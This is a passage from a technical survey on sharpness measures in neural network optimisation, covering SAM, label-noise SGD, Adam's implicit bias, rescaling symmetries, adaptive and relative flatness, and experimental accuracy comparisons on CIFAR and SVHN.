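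The theorem requires ρ to be much smaller than η and training to run for about 1/(ηρ²) steps. It also assumes that the largest eigenvalue stays strictly above the second largest, so it does not cover the end point of this example, where the two are equal.

The alignment comes from SAM's update rule, not from the loss. If SAM had also differentiated through ĝ, the gradient would have aligned with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. Each of SAM's two approximations gives the wrong preference when analysed separately, but together they happen to restore the intended one.

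### With one example per batch, the trace falls

SAM normally runs on small batches, which changes the measure it reduces. Suppose each example has a single output f. At a perfect fit, the Hessian of one example's loss is a multiple of ∇f∇fᵀ, so it has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The gradient of that example's loss points along the matching eigenvector from the start. Each step therefore lowers the largest eigenvalue of one example's Hessian, which is also its trace. On average over the examples, these steps lower the trace of H. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM with batch size one drifts along the manifold in this way, with high probability, for small η and ρ.

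Their demonstration uses four weights and the loss

L = F₁w₃² + F₂w₄²,

where F₁ = w₁² + 6w₂² + 8 and F₂ = 4(1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + 1. The loss is zero when w₃ = w₄ = 0, and w₁ and w₂ give the position on the manifold. The non-zero eigenvalues there are 2F₁ and 2F₂. All three methods quickly reached zero loss, then moved slowly along the manifold towards different points:

| Method | w₁ and w₂ | Non-zero eigenvalues | Trace | Frobenius norm | Pseudo-determinant |
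|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch SAM | 0 and 0 | 16 and 12 | 28 | 20 | 192 |
| Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss | 1 and 1 | 30 and 2 | 32 | 30.1 | 60 |
| SAM with batch size one | 0.8 and 0.14 | 17.5 and 3.8 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 66 |

None of these points minimises the Frobenius norm or the pseudo-determinant. The Frobenius norm is smallest (17.5) near w₁ = 0.56 and w₂ = 0.05, and the pseudo-determinant falls to about 52 elsewhere in the unit square.

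The theory does not cover batch sizes between one example and the full dataset, which include nearly all the sizes people use. If two batches have different top eigenvectors, the gradient cannot align with both at the same weights. Wen and colleagues leave these batch sizes as an open problem.

### Alignment in trained networks

In *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Luo, Truong and colleagues (2024) measured how well the gradient aligned with the eigenvector of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue while training a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SAM. The alignment was poor throughout, and SAM did not lower the largest eigenvalue efficiently. Their theory describes a shorter phase, of about 1/η steps, and allows a larger ρ. In this phase SAM mainly penalises the length of the batch gradient, an effect of order ρ. It also penalises curvature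 along the gradient, at order ρ², but this amounts to penalising the largest eigenvalue only if the gradient is well aligned with that eigenvector.

They also tested the manifold theory with "Reverse-SAM", which perturbs the weights downhill instead of uphill. The curvature term ĝᵀHĝ is the same for ĝ and −ĝ, so they expected the two methods to perform alike if the theory held in practice. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SAM reached 95.5 per cent and Reverse-SAM 94.4 per cent, slightly below plain SGD at 94.8. But the sign of the perturbation matters near the manifold too, so the theory does not predict that Reverse-SAM should match SAM. On a full-batch quadratic loss, Reverse-SAM stops at a distance ρ from the minimum, where its perturbed point is the minimum and the gradient there is zero, so it does not drift along the manifold. The poor alignment is stronger evidence, and the mini-batch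 counterexample would lead one to expect it.

Eigen-SAM estimates the Hessian's top eigenvector every 100 steps and adds part of it to SAM's perturbation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this lowered the largest eigenvalue, and the trace also fell.

*X-SAM* (2026) proves that one SAM step changes the largest eigenvalue very little if the gradient is perpendicular to the top eigenvector. The theorem also assumes that this eigenvalue varies almost entirely along its own eigenvector. Wen and colleagues describe a drift along the manifold, perpendicular to that eigenvector, so this assumption excludes the movement that matters most in their account.

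### Ceilings on the largest eigenvalue

Another argument, which doesn't require alignment, is based on which minima SAM can stay in. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) simplifies SAM's update so that it behaves like ordinary descent with H(I + (ρ/α)H) in place of H, where the constant α replaces the gradient's length. An eigenvalue λ then acts like λ + (ρ/α)λ². With ρ/α = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 acts like 1.1 and an eigenvalue of 100 acts like 1,100, so sharp minima become unstable much sooner than under SGD. The analysis finds that SAM especially disfavours minima whose sharp directions depend on only some of the training examples.

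Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive an explicit ceiling for mini-batch SAM, using the same approach that gave the Frobenius limit for SGD. At any linearly stable perfect fit,

λ₁ ≤ ∛(BΓ/(2ρη²)),

where B is the batch size and Γ is a bound on the average length of the full gradient. With B = 128, η = ρ = 0.1 and Γ = 1, the ceiling is 40. Doubling ρ lowers it to about 32.

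The derivation assumes squared error, a linearised network, gradient noise that follows the Hessian, and a full gradient that is negligible compared with the gradients of single examples. The role of ρ is the least certain part, because ρ lowers the ceiling only if Γ stays fixed. On a full-batch quadratic loss, SAM's gradient settles at a length of ηρλ₁²/(2 − ηλ₁), and substituting this length for Γ makes ρ cancel.

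The experiments support the predicted direction. Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. The rank correlation between the radius ρ and the largest eigenvalue was negative in all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, and statistically significant in 49. In a separate ResNet-18 comparison, the largest eigenvalue was 290.5 after SGD and 166.6 after SAM. These experiments test only the ordering, not the cube root or the height of the ceiling.

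Eigen-SAM targets the largest eigenvalue directly, yet in the same paper it ended at 459.9, far above SAM, though the training settings may have differed. Across all settings, peak test accuracy also rose with the predicted ceiling on sharpness, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, so the settings that permit sharper minima did better. This may only be because large learning rates combined with large radii disrupt training.

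Even without any perturbation, full-batch gradient descent limits the largest Hessian eigenvalue to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) trained several networks from identical initial weights, varying only the learning rate. Below a critical rate, the final largest eigenvalue hardly changed with η. Above it, the eigenvalue fell in line with 2/η as the rate increased, while the sum of the absolute weights grew.

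### Why noisy labels lower the trace

Label-noise SGD has a preference that does not depend on a ceiling. Suppose that the loss is half the squared error, that each example has one output f, and that SGD uses one example per step and adds fresh noise of variance σ² to its label. Near the manifold, the following happens:

1. At a perfect fit the only error is the added noise, so the gradient is the noise times ∇f. Its mean is zero and its covariance is σ²H.
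2. This noise never pushes along the manifold, because every ∇f is perpendicular to it. The weights jitter across the manifold instead.
3. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, each step adds variance η²σ²λ, while the loss pulls the weights back by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The two balance at a variance of ησ²/(2 − ηλ), or about ½ησ² for small η. Steeper directions receive more noise and a proportionally stronger pull, so the jitter is equal in all of them.
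4. By Hutchinson's argument, equal jitter of this size raises the average loss by ¼ησ²tr(H). Moving along the manifold towards a smaller trace reduces that extra loss, so the average gradient points that way.

In the three-weight example, x and y would jitter equally and t would settle at 2, the minimum of the trace, instead of moving on to 1.59 as it does under full-batch SAM. The drift per step is of order η², so it becomes noticeable after about 1/η² steps. Without fresh noise, SGD would stop at an exact fit, because every example's gradient is zero there.

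Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, recount how the proof developed. Blanc and colleagues (2020) showed that label-noise SGD moves away from a perfect fit unless the trace is locally smallest there. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended this to constant learning rates, more general losses and SGD with momentum. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) followed the weights for the full 1/η² steps and allowed other kinds of gradient noise. In general, the drift lowers a sum of curvatures weighted according to the noise. This sum becomes the trace when the noise covariance is proportional to H.

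*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for one class of non-linear networks, label-noise SGD does not get stuck at a poor local minimum of the trace. With a small enough step size, it comes arbitrarily close, with high probability, to the smallest trace of any perfect fit. The networks have one hidden layer, output weights fixed at 1 and an activation function such as z³ + z, and the inputs must have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. ReLU networks do not meet these conditions. At the smallest trace, all the hidden units give the same response as one another to any given training example, so the network has in effect learned a single feature.

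### Adam lowers a sum of square roots

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it rather than SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Under label noise near the manifold, the squared gradient of weight i averages σ²Hᵢᵢ, so Adam divides that weight's step by a quantity proportional to √Hᵢᵢ.

This changes the measure. Rescale each weight so that Adam's step becomes an ordinary SGD step. In the new coordinates the noise is still proportional to the Hessian, so the drift again lowers the trace, but it is now the trace of the rescaled Hessian, which is the sum of Hᵢᵢ/√vᵢ. The drift treats v as fixed while it moves, and the gradient of Hᵢᵢ/√Hᵢᵢ with the denominator held fixed is twice the gradient of √Hᵢᵢ. Adam therefore lowers

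√H₁₁ + √H₂₂ + … + √H_dd.

Li and colleagues prove this for small learning rates η, provided that the averaging window for v grows in proportion to 1/η². Momentum doesn't change the measure, so RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, reduces the same one. For a variant they call AdamE-λ, the measure uses the power 1 − λ instead of the square root. They also cite earlier work in which full-batch Adam with common settings tends to increase sharpness. Both results can be true, because the earlier one covers a shorter stretch of training and has no gradient noise.

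Adam's measure can differ between Hessians with the same eigenvalues. For example, a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0 has the same eigenvalues as a two-by-two Hessian whose entries are all 2, but the measure is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. Adam is therefore biased towards solutions whose curvature is concentrated on a few weights. In a two-weight example with noisy labels, where the perfect fits form an ellipse, SGD went to the flattest points, at the tips of the ellipse, while Adam stopped closer to an axis, where one weight is nearly zero.

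Adam's bias helps in sparse regression, where most of the true coefficients are zero. Suppose a diagonal network represents each coefficient as u² − v² and all inputs have the same average size. The smallest trace for given coefficients β is then proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, and the smallest value of Adam's measure is proportional to Σ√|βᵢ|. For the sparse vector (3, 0, 0, 0) and the dense vector (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7), Σ|βᵢ| is 3 and 2.8 respectively, so SGD with label noise is biased toward the dense vector. Σ√|βᵢ| is 1.73 and 3.35, so Adam is biased toward the sparse one. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Adam needed less data than SGD to recover the sparse coefficients.

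In deep matrix factorisation, Adam did not outperform SGD. Li and colleagues think this is probably because Adam's measure does not favour low rank. However, a calculation for a two-layer factorisation of a fully observed matrix suggests that Adam's measure, at its minimum, favours low rank more strongly than the trace does. In this case the diagonal entries of the Hessian are the squared lengths of the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂. The smallest value of Adam's measure for a given product is 2dΣ√sᵢ, which is the formula for the smallest trace with each singular value replaced by its square root. For matrices with singular values (3, 3) and (5, 0.5), the sums of square roots are 3.46 and 2.94, a bigger relative difference than the trace gives. Training may not reach this minimum, though. The slope of a square root grows without limit near zero, so the drift could switch off small hidden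 units too early and leave the weights at a poor local minimum.

### When SGD prefers a sharper solution

The trace theorems for SGD need gradient noise proportional to the Hessian. With several outputs this fails as soon as some labels are noisier than others. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues work out the consequences in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*. They start from earlier results that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

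L + (η/4) × average of ‖batch gradient‖².

Among the minima of L, this selects the one where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. Full-batch gradient descent does not select among them this way, because its gradient is zero at every minimum.

Fluctuation and sharpness are related but different quantities. If the remaining errors are pure label noise, the trace sums the squared gradients of all outputs equally, while the fluctuation weights each output by its noise variance. When every output has the same variance and the noises are uncorrelated, the two are proportional and SGD favours the flattest minimum. When the variances differ, a nearly noise-free output adds almost nothing to the fluctuation, so SGD can leave it very sharp.

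Xu and colleagues solve this exactly for a linear network with D layers, trained on labels equal to Vx plus noise that the network cannot fit. They prove that all minimisers of the modified objective have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, the trace lies between a constant times D√κ and a constant times Dκ. The smallest available trace does not depend on the noise.

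A small case makes this concrete. Let the network have two layers and two outputs, let V be the identity and the inputs uncorrelated with variance 1, and let the noise have standard deviation 1 on the first output and s on the second. The theorem gives a trace of

√(2(1 + s²)) × (1 + 1/s) + 2√2(1 + s)/√(1 + s²).

At s = 1 this is 8, the smallest possible value. It rises to 18.7 at s = 10 and about 146 at s = 100. The increase occurs because the noise affects the two layers differently. The gradient of a second-layer weight contains the output noise times the activity of a hidden unit, whereas the gradient of a first-layer weight contains the noise of the outputs it feeds, multiplied by second-layer weights. For the less noisy output, a tiny first-layer weight and a large second-layer weight minimise the gradient noise. At s = 10 their squares are 0.14 and 7.1, whereas both would be 1 in the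 flattest arrangement.

The claim that SGD tends toward flat solutions also fails here under other sharpness measures. At s = 10, the Frobenius norm is 11.4 when it could be 4, the largest eigenvalue is 8.5 when it could be 2, and the pseudo-determinant is 111 when it could be 16.

Xu and colleagues then trained ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers on regression and classification tasks. In all of them, more unequal label noise led to a larger trace. The effect levelled off at extreme noise ratios, which they attribute to runs too short to reach the sharpest minima. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the rise in sharpness, which supports batch noise as the cause. They suggest that language models may face the same imbalance, because a word like "the" is easier to predict than a noun, but they did not measure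 this.

The theory includes only the leading-order effect of a small learning rate and describes only where training ends. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that large learning rates might suppress the sharpening. The theory also applies only when training errors persist, because a network that fits every noisy label exactly has no gradient fluctuation left to produce the preference.

### Flatter valleys early in training

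Other work still finds that SGD tends to reach flat minima. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network on MNIST with SGD and, at many checkpoints, continued a copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise, each copy descended within the valley it was already in. Copies that branched off later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. Copies that branched off after a certain point, which the paper calls the freezing time, all ended with nearly the same test errors. Across a grid of learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting, stronger noise delayed freezing and led to flatter final weights.

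Yang and colleagues define flatness as 1 divided by the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, so it is closer to the determinant than to the trace. Part of the increase in flatness may be spurious, because flatness also rose during the noise-free continuations. They attribute this partly to ReLU networks shifting weight between layers without changing their function, and argue that it affected all the copies similarly. Growing confidence also shrinks the Hessian under cross-entropy, and the reported late rise in test loss suggests that the networks were becoming more confident.

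These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues study hops between separate valleys early in training, when gradients are still large, whereas the minimal-fluctuation theory concerns the choice among connected minima at the end. The two-valley model Yang and colleagues use to explain their results also assumes that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so a sharper valley is always noisier. The model therefore cannot predict which valley SGD would choose if the sharper one had less noisy gradients.

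## Rescaling the weights without changing the network

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number k multiplies its output by k. Multiplying all the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by k and dividing those of the next layer by k therefore leaves every prediction the same, because the two changes cancel. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* uses this fact to make the best-known objection to sharpness measures. The rescaled network generalises exactly as well as the original, but a suitable k can make the trace, the Frobenius norm and the largest eigenvalue of its loss Hessian H as large as one likes.

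To see why, let D be the diagonal matrix of scale factors, so that rescaling turns the weights w into Dw. Since L(Dw) = L(w) for every w, differentiating twice gives

H(Dw) = D⁻¹H(w)D⁻¹.

If k is above 1, the diagonal entries of H shrink by a factor of k² for the first of the two layers and grow by the same factor for the second. At a minimum of the loss, no diagonal entry is negative, and at least one is positive unless H is zero. A suitable k makes that positive entry arbitrarily large, and none of the three measures can be smaller than a diagonal entry, so all three become arbitrarily large too. Rescaling can also make the loss steep in many directions at once. If H has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, the paper proves that, for any chosen value, some rescaled copy of the network has at least r − m eigenvalues above it. With 50,000 non-zero eigenvalues and 1,280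 weights in the smallest layer, at least 48,720 directions can be made this steep.

The weights can also be rescaled one hidden unit at a time. According to *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), if the activation function satisfies σ(kt) = kᵖσ(t), multiplying a unit's incoming weights by k and dividing its outgoing weights by kᵖ leaves the network unchanged. For ReLU, p is 1. Swapping hidden units also leaves the network unchanged, but this only reorders the weights, so every eigenvalue of H stays the same.

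Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region instead of by curvature does not avoid the problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the region where the loss is below ε is a strip along the curve ab = 1. Its width at each a is 2√ε/a, and its total area is also infinite. All minima are equally flat by this measure, so a Bayesian argument for volume needs a prior that makes very large weights improbable.

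### The determinant's invariance

Tahmasebi and colleagues present the determinant as a measure that escapes the objection. Their proof takes one line. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

det H(Dw) = det H(w) / (det D)²,

and the two sides agree whenever det D = 1.

Their theorem assumes that no diagonal D of determinant one changes the loss. Where no weight is zero, such a loss depends only on the product of all the weights, as in a chain with one unit per layer. The proof only requires that the particular D being used has determinant one and leaves the loss unchanged. But many rescalings of a ReLU network have a different determinant. For two adjacent layers with n₁ and n₂ weights, det D is k^(n₁ − n₂), as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* had already calculated. If a hidden unit has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the former and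 halving the latter gives det D = 2⁷⁷⁴, which divides the determinant of H by 2¹⁵⁴⁸. Wherever the determinant is positive, a penalty on it would therefore favor increasing the incoming weights.

Tahmasebi and colleagues illustrate the claim with the loss (x₁x₂ − 1)², which is the two-weight network again. Here D has entries k and 1/k, so det D is 1 and the Hessian's determinant is invariant. But that determinant is zero at every minimum, so it can't help choose between fits.

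The determinant is zero at every minimum of a ReLU network, not only in this example, provided that H exists there and some hidden unit has non-zero weights. The cause is the same rescaling symmetry that made an invariant measure desirable. As k varies, the rescaled copies of a network trace a curve in weight space along which the loss is constant. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the curvature in the direction of this curve is also zero, and H has a zero eigenvalue.

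Tahmasebi and colleagues mean the pseudo-determinant, which is not zero, but their invariance proof covers only the ordinary determinant. In the example, the pseudo-determinant equals the trace, so it rises from 4 at (1, 1) to 200.02 at (10, 0.1).

The proof fails for the pseudo-determinant because rescaling can change its terms by different factors. If H has r non-zero eigenvalues, the pseudo-determinant is the sum of the determinants of all the r × r submatrices that keep the same rows as columns. Rescaling divides each determinant by the square of the product of its r scale factors. When r equals the number of weights, the only such submatrix is H itself and the product is 1, but when r is smaller, there are many submatrices and their products generally differ. In the example, the submatrices are the two diagonal entries, 2x₂² and 2x₁², and one shrinks by a factor of k² while the other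 grows by the same factor.

### Sampling distributions that respect a symmetry

Tahmasebi and colleagues define a general sharpness measure by averaging a function of ½vᵀHv over perturbations v drawn from a distribution μ. They prove that if a group of linear symmetries of the loss leaves μ unchanged, it also leaves the sharpness measure unchanged, for any choice of the functions φ and ψ. For a symmetry A, the value of ½vᵀHv at the weights Aw equals its value at w with v replaced by A⁻¹v. Since v and A⁻¹v have the same distribution when A leaves μ unchanged, the averages at w and Aw are equal.

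A standard Gaussian is unchanged by any rotation, so rotating the hidden layer of a linear network doesn't change any measure built from that Gaussian.

For rescaling, the theorem requires an invariant measure that cannot be sampled, because the only invariant probability distribution never perturbs the rescaled weights. Suppose that multiplying v₁ by 2 and dividing v₂ by 2 leaves a probability distribution unchanged. Then |v₁| must be as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on. Since the total probability is 1, infinitely many bands can have the same probability only if it is zero, so v₁ is always zero. The same argument applies to v₂.

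Tahmasebi and colleagues show that if μ has a density, that density must instead depend only on the product v₁v₂…v_d. The uniform measure over the whole weight space meets this condition, but Det-SAM samples from a cube, which breaks the invariance. For a cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, the reciprocal of the squared average of exp(−½vᵀHv) grows from 2.47 at (1, 1) to 127 at (10, 0.1). That is a factor of about 52, close to the factor of 50 for the trace.

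### Perturbing each weight in proportion to its size

A distribution that changes with the weights is not subject to this limit. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proposed adaptive SAM, which lets a weight of 10 move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. It looks for the largest loss over perturbations ε that satisfy

‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where T is diagonal with entries |wᵢ|. Rescaling the network stretches the weights and the allowed perturbations by the same factors. Each perturbation of the original therefore has a counterpart that produces the same function and the same loss, so the maximum does not change. Kwon and colleagues also consider a version that gives all the weights in a convolutional filter the same scale, the length of the filter.

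This replaces H with THT, the adaptive Hessian that Cheng and colleagues use for their measurements. At every perfect fit of the two-weight network, all four entries of THT equal 2, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. Its trace, Frobenius norm, largest eigenvalue and pseudo-determinant are therefore all 4.

A penalty that has the same value for all rescaled copies of a network does not move the weights from one copy to another. Kwon and colleagues show this for the loss |a·ReLU(b) − 0.04|, where SAM moves toward the balanced fit (0.2, 0.2) and adaptive SAM settles at a fit near its starting point. From (0.3, 0.033), SAM with a perturbation radius of 0.05 does not settle in the loss valley, whereas adaptive SAM converges from both starting points they tried if its radius is below √2.

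The invariance is only approximate in practice, because Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to every entry of T for stability. With their value of 0.01, the trace of the adaptive Hessian is 4.08 at (1, 1), 4.42 at (10, 0.1) and 244 at (1000, 0.001). The constant also appears in their generalisation bound, whose complexity term increases with ‖w‖²/(η²ρ²). For a fixed ρ, a smaller η improves the invariance but loosens the bound. The bound is also not invariant, even though its sharpness term nearly is, because ‖w‖² changes under rescaling.

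### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, arrive at a similar correction from a different starting point. They take one layer with weight matrix W, which acts on features φ(x) that the earlier layers have computed. Changing the features by Aφ(x), for some matrix A, has the same effect as changing the weights by WA:

W(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (W + WA)φ(x).

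A weight change of this kind is automatically proportional to the weights. Averaging over random rotations A of size δ raises the loss at a minimum by about δ²κ/2m, where m is the number of features and

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ tr(Hₛₛ′), summed over all pairs of rows s and s′ of W.

Here wₛ is row s, and Hₛₛ′ contains the second derivatives with respect to the weights in rows s and s′. Petzka and colleagues call κ relative flatness, although a larger κ means a sharper minimum.

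Multiplying W by k multiplies the dot products by k² and divides the traces by k², so κ does not change when whole layers trade scale. It can change when a single feature does. Suppose an output adds two features, each with mean square 1, using weights of 1, and the loss is squared error. Then κ is 2 × 4 = 8. If the first feature grows tenfold and its weight shrinks to 0.1, κ becomes 1.01 × 202, or about 204, while the trace of the adaptive Hessian stays at 4. Petzka and colleagues repair this by standardising each feature over the training set before computing κ. (Their theorem divides by what it calls the variance, but the factor cancels only with the standard deviation.)

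For linear regression with squared error, κ reduces to a multiple of ‖w‖², the ordinary ridge penalty. The plain trace is the same for all weights in this case, so penalising it would have no effect. Correcting for scale therefore removes an ambiguity and also makes the measure depend on the size of the function.

Petzka and colleagues connect κ to the generalisation gap, but only under the demanding conditions that the training examples represent the data well and that small changes to the features do not change the correct label. Their general bound shrinks as n^(−2/(4 + m)) for n examples and m features. With 50,000 examples and 512 features, that factor is 0.96, so more data barely tightens the bound. They expect real data to be easier than this worst case.

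Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023), in *FAM*, add a multiple of the penultimate layer's κ to the training loss. Restricting the penalty to one layer keeps the computation manageable, though training can still take 20 to 40 per cent longer than with SAM or no penalty. For large layers they use the approximation ‖W‖²tr(H), with H restricted to that layer, which needs only Hutchinson's estimator.

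### Measuring curvature with a metric

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* also raises a broader objection. Describing the same network with new parameters, for example by stretching part of a weight's axis, can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others. This can change the ordinary determinant too.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, attribute the problem to an unstated choice of metric. A metric is a positive-definite matrix G that gives a small weight change v the squared length vᵀGv. The usual choice is the identity matrix, which disappears from the formulas, so people forget to convert it when they change coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues replace H with G⁻¹H. Recording the weight a in units ten times smaller changes its value to 10a and divides the corresponding diagonal entries of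 both H and G by 100, so their ratio stays the same. In general, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum are the same in all coordinates, and so are its trace and determinant. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also unchanged, so it can replace the squared Frobenius norm.

This does not solve the rescaling problem, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinates, and with the identity metric at both, their traces still differ by a factor of 50. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish the two problems and leave symmetries like this one to future work. A solution needs a metric that varies with the weights so that G(Dw) = D⁻¹G(w)D⁻¹. The diagonal metric with entries 1/wᵢ² does this, and G⁻¹H then has exactly the same eigenvalues as the adaptive Hessian. This metric also gives a usable version of the determinant, det(G⁻¹H + cI) with c > 0, which is invariant and nonzero.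 At every perfect fit of the two-weight network, it equals c(c + 4).

The Fisher information matrix follows the same rule, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it is singular in overparameterised networks and so is not a valid metric. Also, when a classifier fits the data perfectly, the Fisher matrix equals H, so measuring H against it gives an eigenvalue of 1 in every curved direction. All the sharpness measures would then only count those directions.

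Transformers have more symmetries than these. Their attention scores depend on the query and key weight matrices only through their product, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the scores unchanged. Scaling by the size of each weight does not make the penalty invariant to such changes. For example, take the loss (u·v − 1)² for two-component vectors u and v. At u = v = (1, 0), both the ordinary trace and the adaptive trace are 4. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees leaves u·v and the ordinary trace unchanged but halves the adaptive trace.

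*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites an argument that meaningful sharpness measures for transformers require a quotient manifold, a space that treats all weight settings linked by a symmetry as one point. Its own theorem for transformers applies only to regular parts of weight space, where no symmetry except the identity leaves the weights unchanged. A hidden unit whose weights are all zero violates that condition because rescaling leaves them at zero.

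### Why a penalty can work without being invariant

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) replies that sharp minima that generalise well are pathological constructions, and that sharpness tracks test error in the networks that training produces. The two-weight network gives the first claim some support. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, because both squares change at the same rate. Starting at a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, it ends near (1.02, 0.98), where the trace is 4.004, barely above the minimum of 4. Training from an ordinary starting point does not reach the copy at (10, 0.1).

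A trace penalty also favours some rescaled copies of a network over others. Let T₁ and T₂ be the traces for two adjacent layers. After rescaling, their sum is T₁/k² + k²T₂. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and its minimum, 2√(T₁T₂), is unchanged by rescaling. Fully minimising the ordinary trace therefore penalises each function according to its flattest copy, so the sharp copies in the objection do not affect the result. This is why, in the two-layer linear network, minimising a trace that depends on the factorisation led to the nuclear norm, which depends only on the product.

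Weight decay works in the same way. The sum a² + b² changes under rescaling, but its smallest value for a given product p = ab is 2|p|, which depends only on the function. Cheng and colleagues use weight decay to distinguish a useful penalty from a valid measure. They consider invariance under rescaling desirable but not necessary even for a measure, since rescaling is only one of many ways to change how the same function is represented.

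A non-invariant penalty can have the advantage of moving the weights to where gradient descent is stable at higher learning rates. At (10, 0.1), gradient descent is unstable for learning rates above 0.01, while at (1, 1) it is stable for rates up to 0.5. Penalising the ordinary trace moves the weights towards (1, 1), but penalising the adaptive trace does not. However, a falling trace is poor evidence of a better function, because going from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) lowers the trace by 98 per cent without changing any predictions.

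The reply fails when a penalty has no minimum among the copies. If normalisation makes the loss independent of the overall size of the weights, so that L(cw) = L(w), then H(cw) = H(w)/c². Larger weights reduce the trace, the Frobenius norm, the largest eigenvalue and the pseudo-determinant towards zero for every function, and a penalty on any of them cannot tell functions apart. Weight decay restores the choice. With a trace penalty of strength τ and weight decay of strength μ, the combined cost is

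τ tr(H)/c² + μc²‖w‖²,

and its smallest value over c is 2√(τμ‖w‖²tr(H)). The product under the root is the simplified relative flatness of Adilova and colleagues, here for all the weights at once. Two penalties that both depend on scale combine into one that does not.

Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that making the penalty invariant to rescaling improves accuracy, but by less than adding the penalty does. Averaged over eight architectures on CIFAR-100, SAM was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than SGD, and adaptive SAM was another 0.75 points more accurate than SAM. They tuned the radius for adaptive SAM but took the radius for SAM from earlier work, so some of adaptive SAM's extra gain may come from tuning.

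## Whether the choice of measure affects performance on new data

Only one published experiment appears to compare the test performance of the same network trained with trace, Frobenius and determinant penalties. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran it to evaluate Frob-SAM and Det-SAM. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used three versions of each dataset: the full set, one with only the first 10 per cent of the training images, and the full set with wrong labels on 20 per cent of the training images. The table gives the mean test accuracy over four random seeds, with standard errors.

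| Training data | Trace | Frobenius | Determinant | SGD | SAM | Adaptive SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.04 ± 0.07 | 94.96 ± 0.05 | 95.10 ± 0.03 | 94.81 ± 0.07 | 95.54 ± 0.06 | 95.49 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.61 ± 0.08 | 77.16 ± 0.16 | 77.64 ± 0.12 | 77.00 ± 0.11 | 78.62 ± 0.02 | 78.91 ± 0.06 |
| SVHN | 96.37 ± 0.04 | 96.26 ± 0.05 | 96.32 ± 0.05 | 96.06 ± 0.08 | 96.45 ± 0.03 | 96.18 ± 0.05 |
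| CIFAR-10, 10% of images | 74.46 ± 0.39 | 74.49 ± 1.15 | 74.22 ± 0.80 | 74.98 ± 0.92 | 72.96 ± 0.77 | 74.80 ± 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of images | 37.50 ± 0.78 | 38.30 ± 0.89 | 37.48 ± 0.42 | 37.64 ± 0.88 | 36.87 ± 0.47 | 37.40 ± 0.66 |
| SVHN, 10% of images | 89.90 ± 0.32 | 89.23 ± 0.32 | 89.85 ± 0.13 | 89.89 ± 0.27 | 89.80 ± 0.19 | 89.21 ± 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels | 87.20 ± 0.12 | 87.57 ± 0.10 | 83.61 ± 0.06 | 82.78 ± 0.20 | 85.42 ± 0.08 | 85.88 ± 0.12 |
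| CIFAR-100, 20% wrong labels | 65.29 ± 0.12 | 65.73 ± 0.22 | 64.73 ± 0.29 | 64.16 ± 0.22 | 66.12 ± 0.13 | 67.78 ± 0.04 |
| SVHN, 20% wrong labels | 91.01 ± 0.44 | 90.11 ± 0.20 | 90.56 ± 0.09 | 87.78 ± 0.16 | 90.66 ± 0.16 | 89.54 ± 0.12 |

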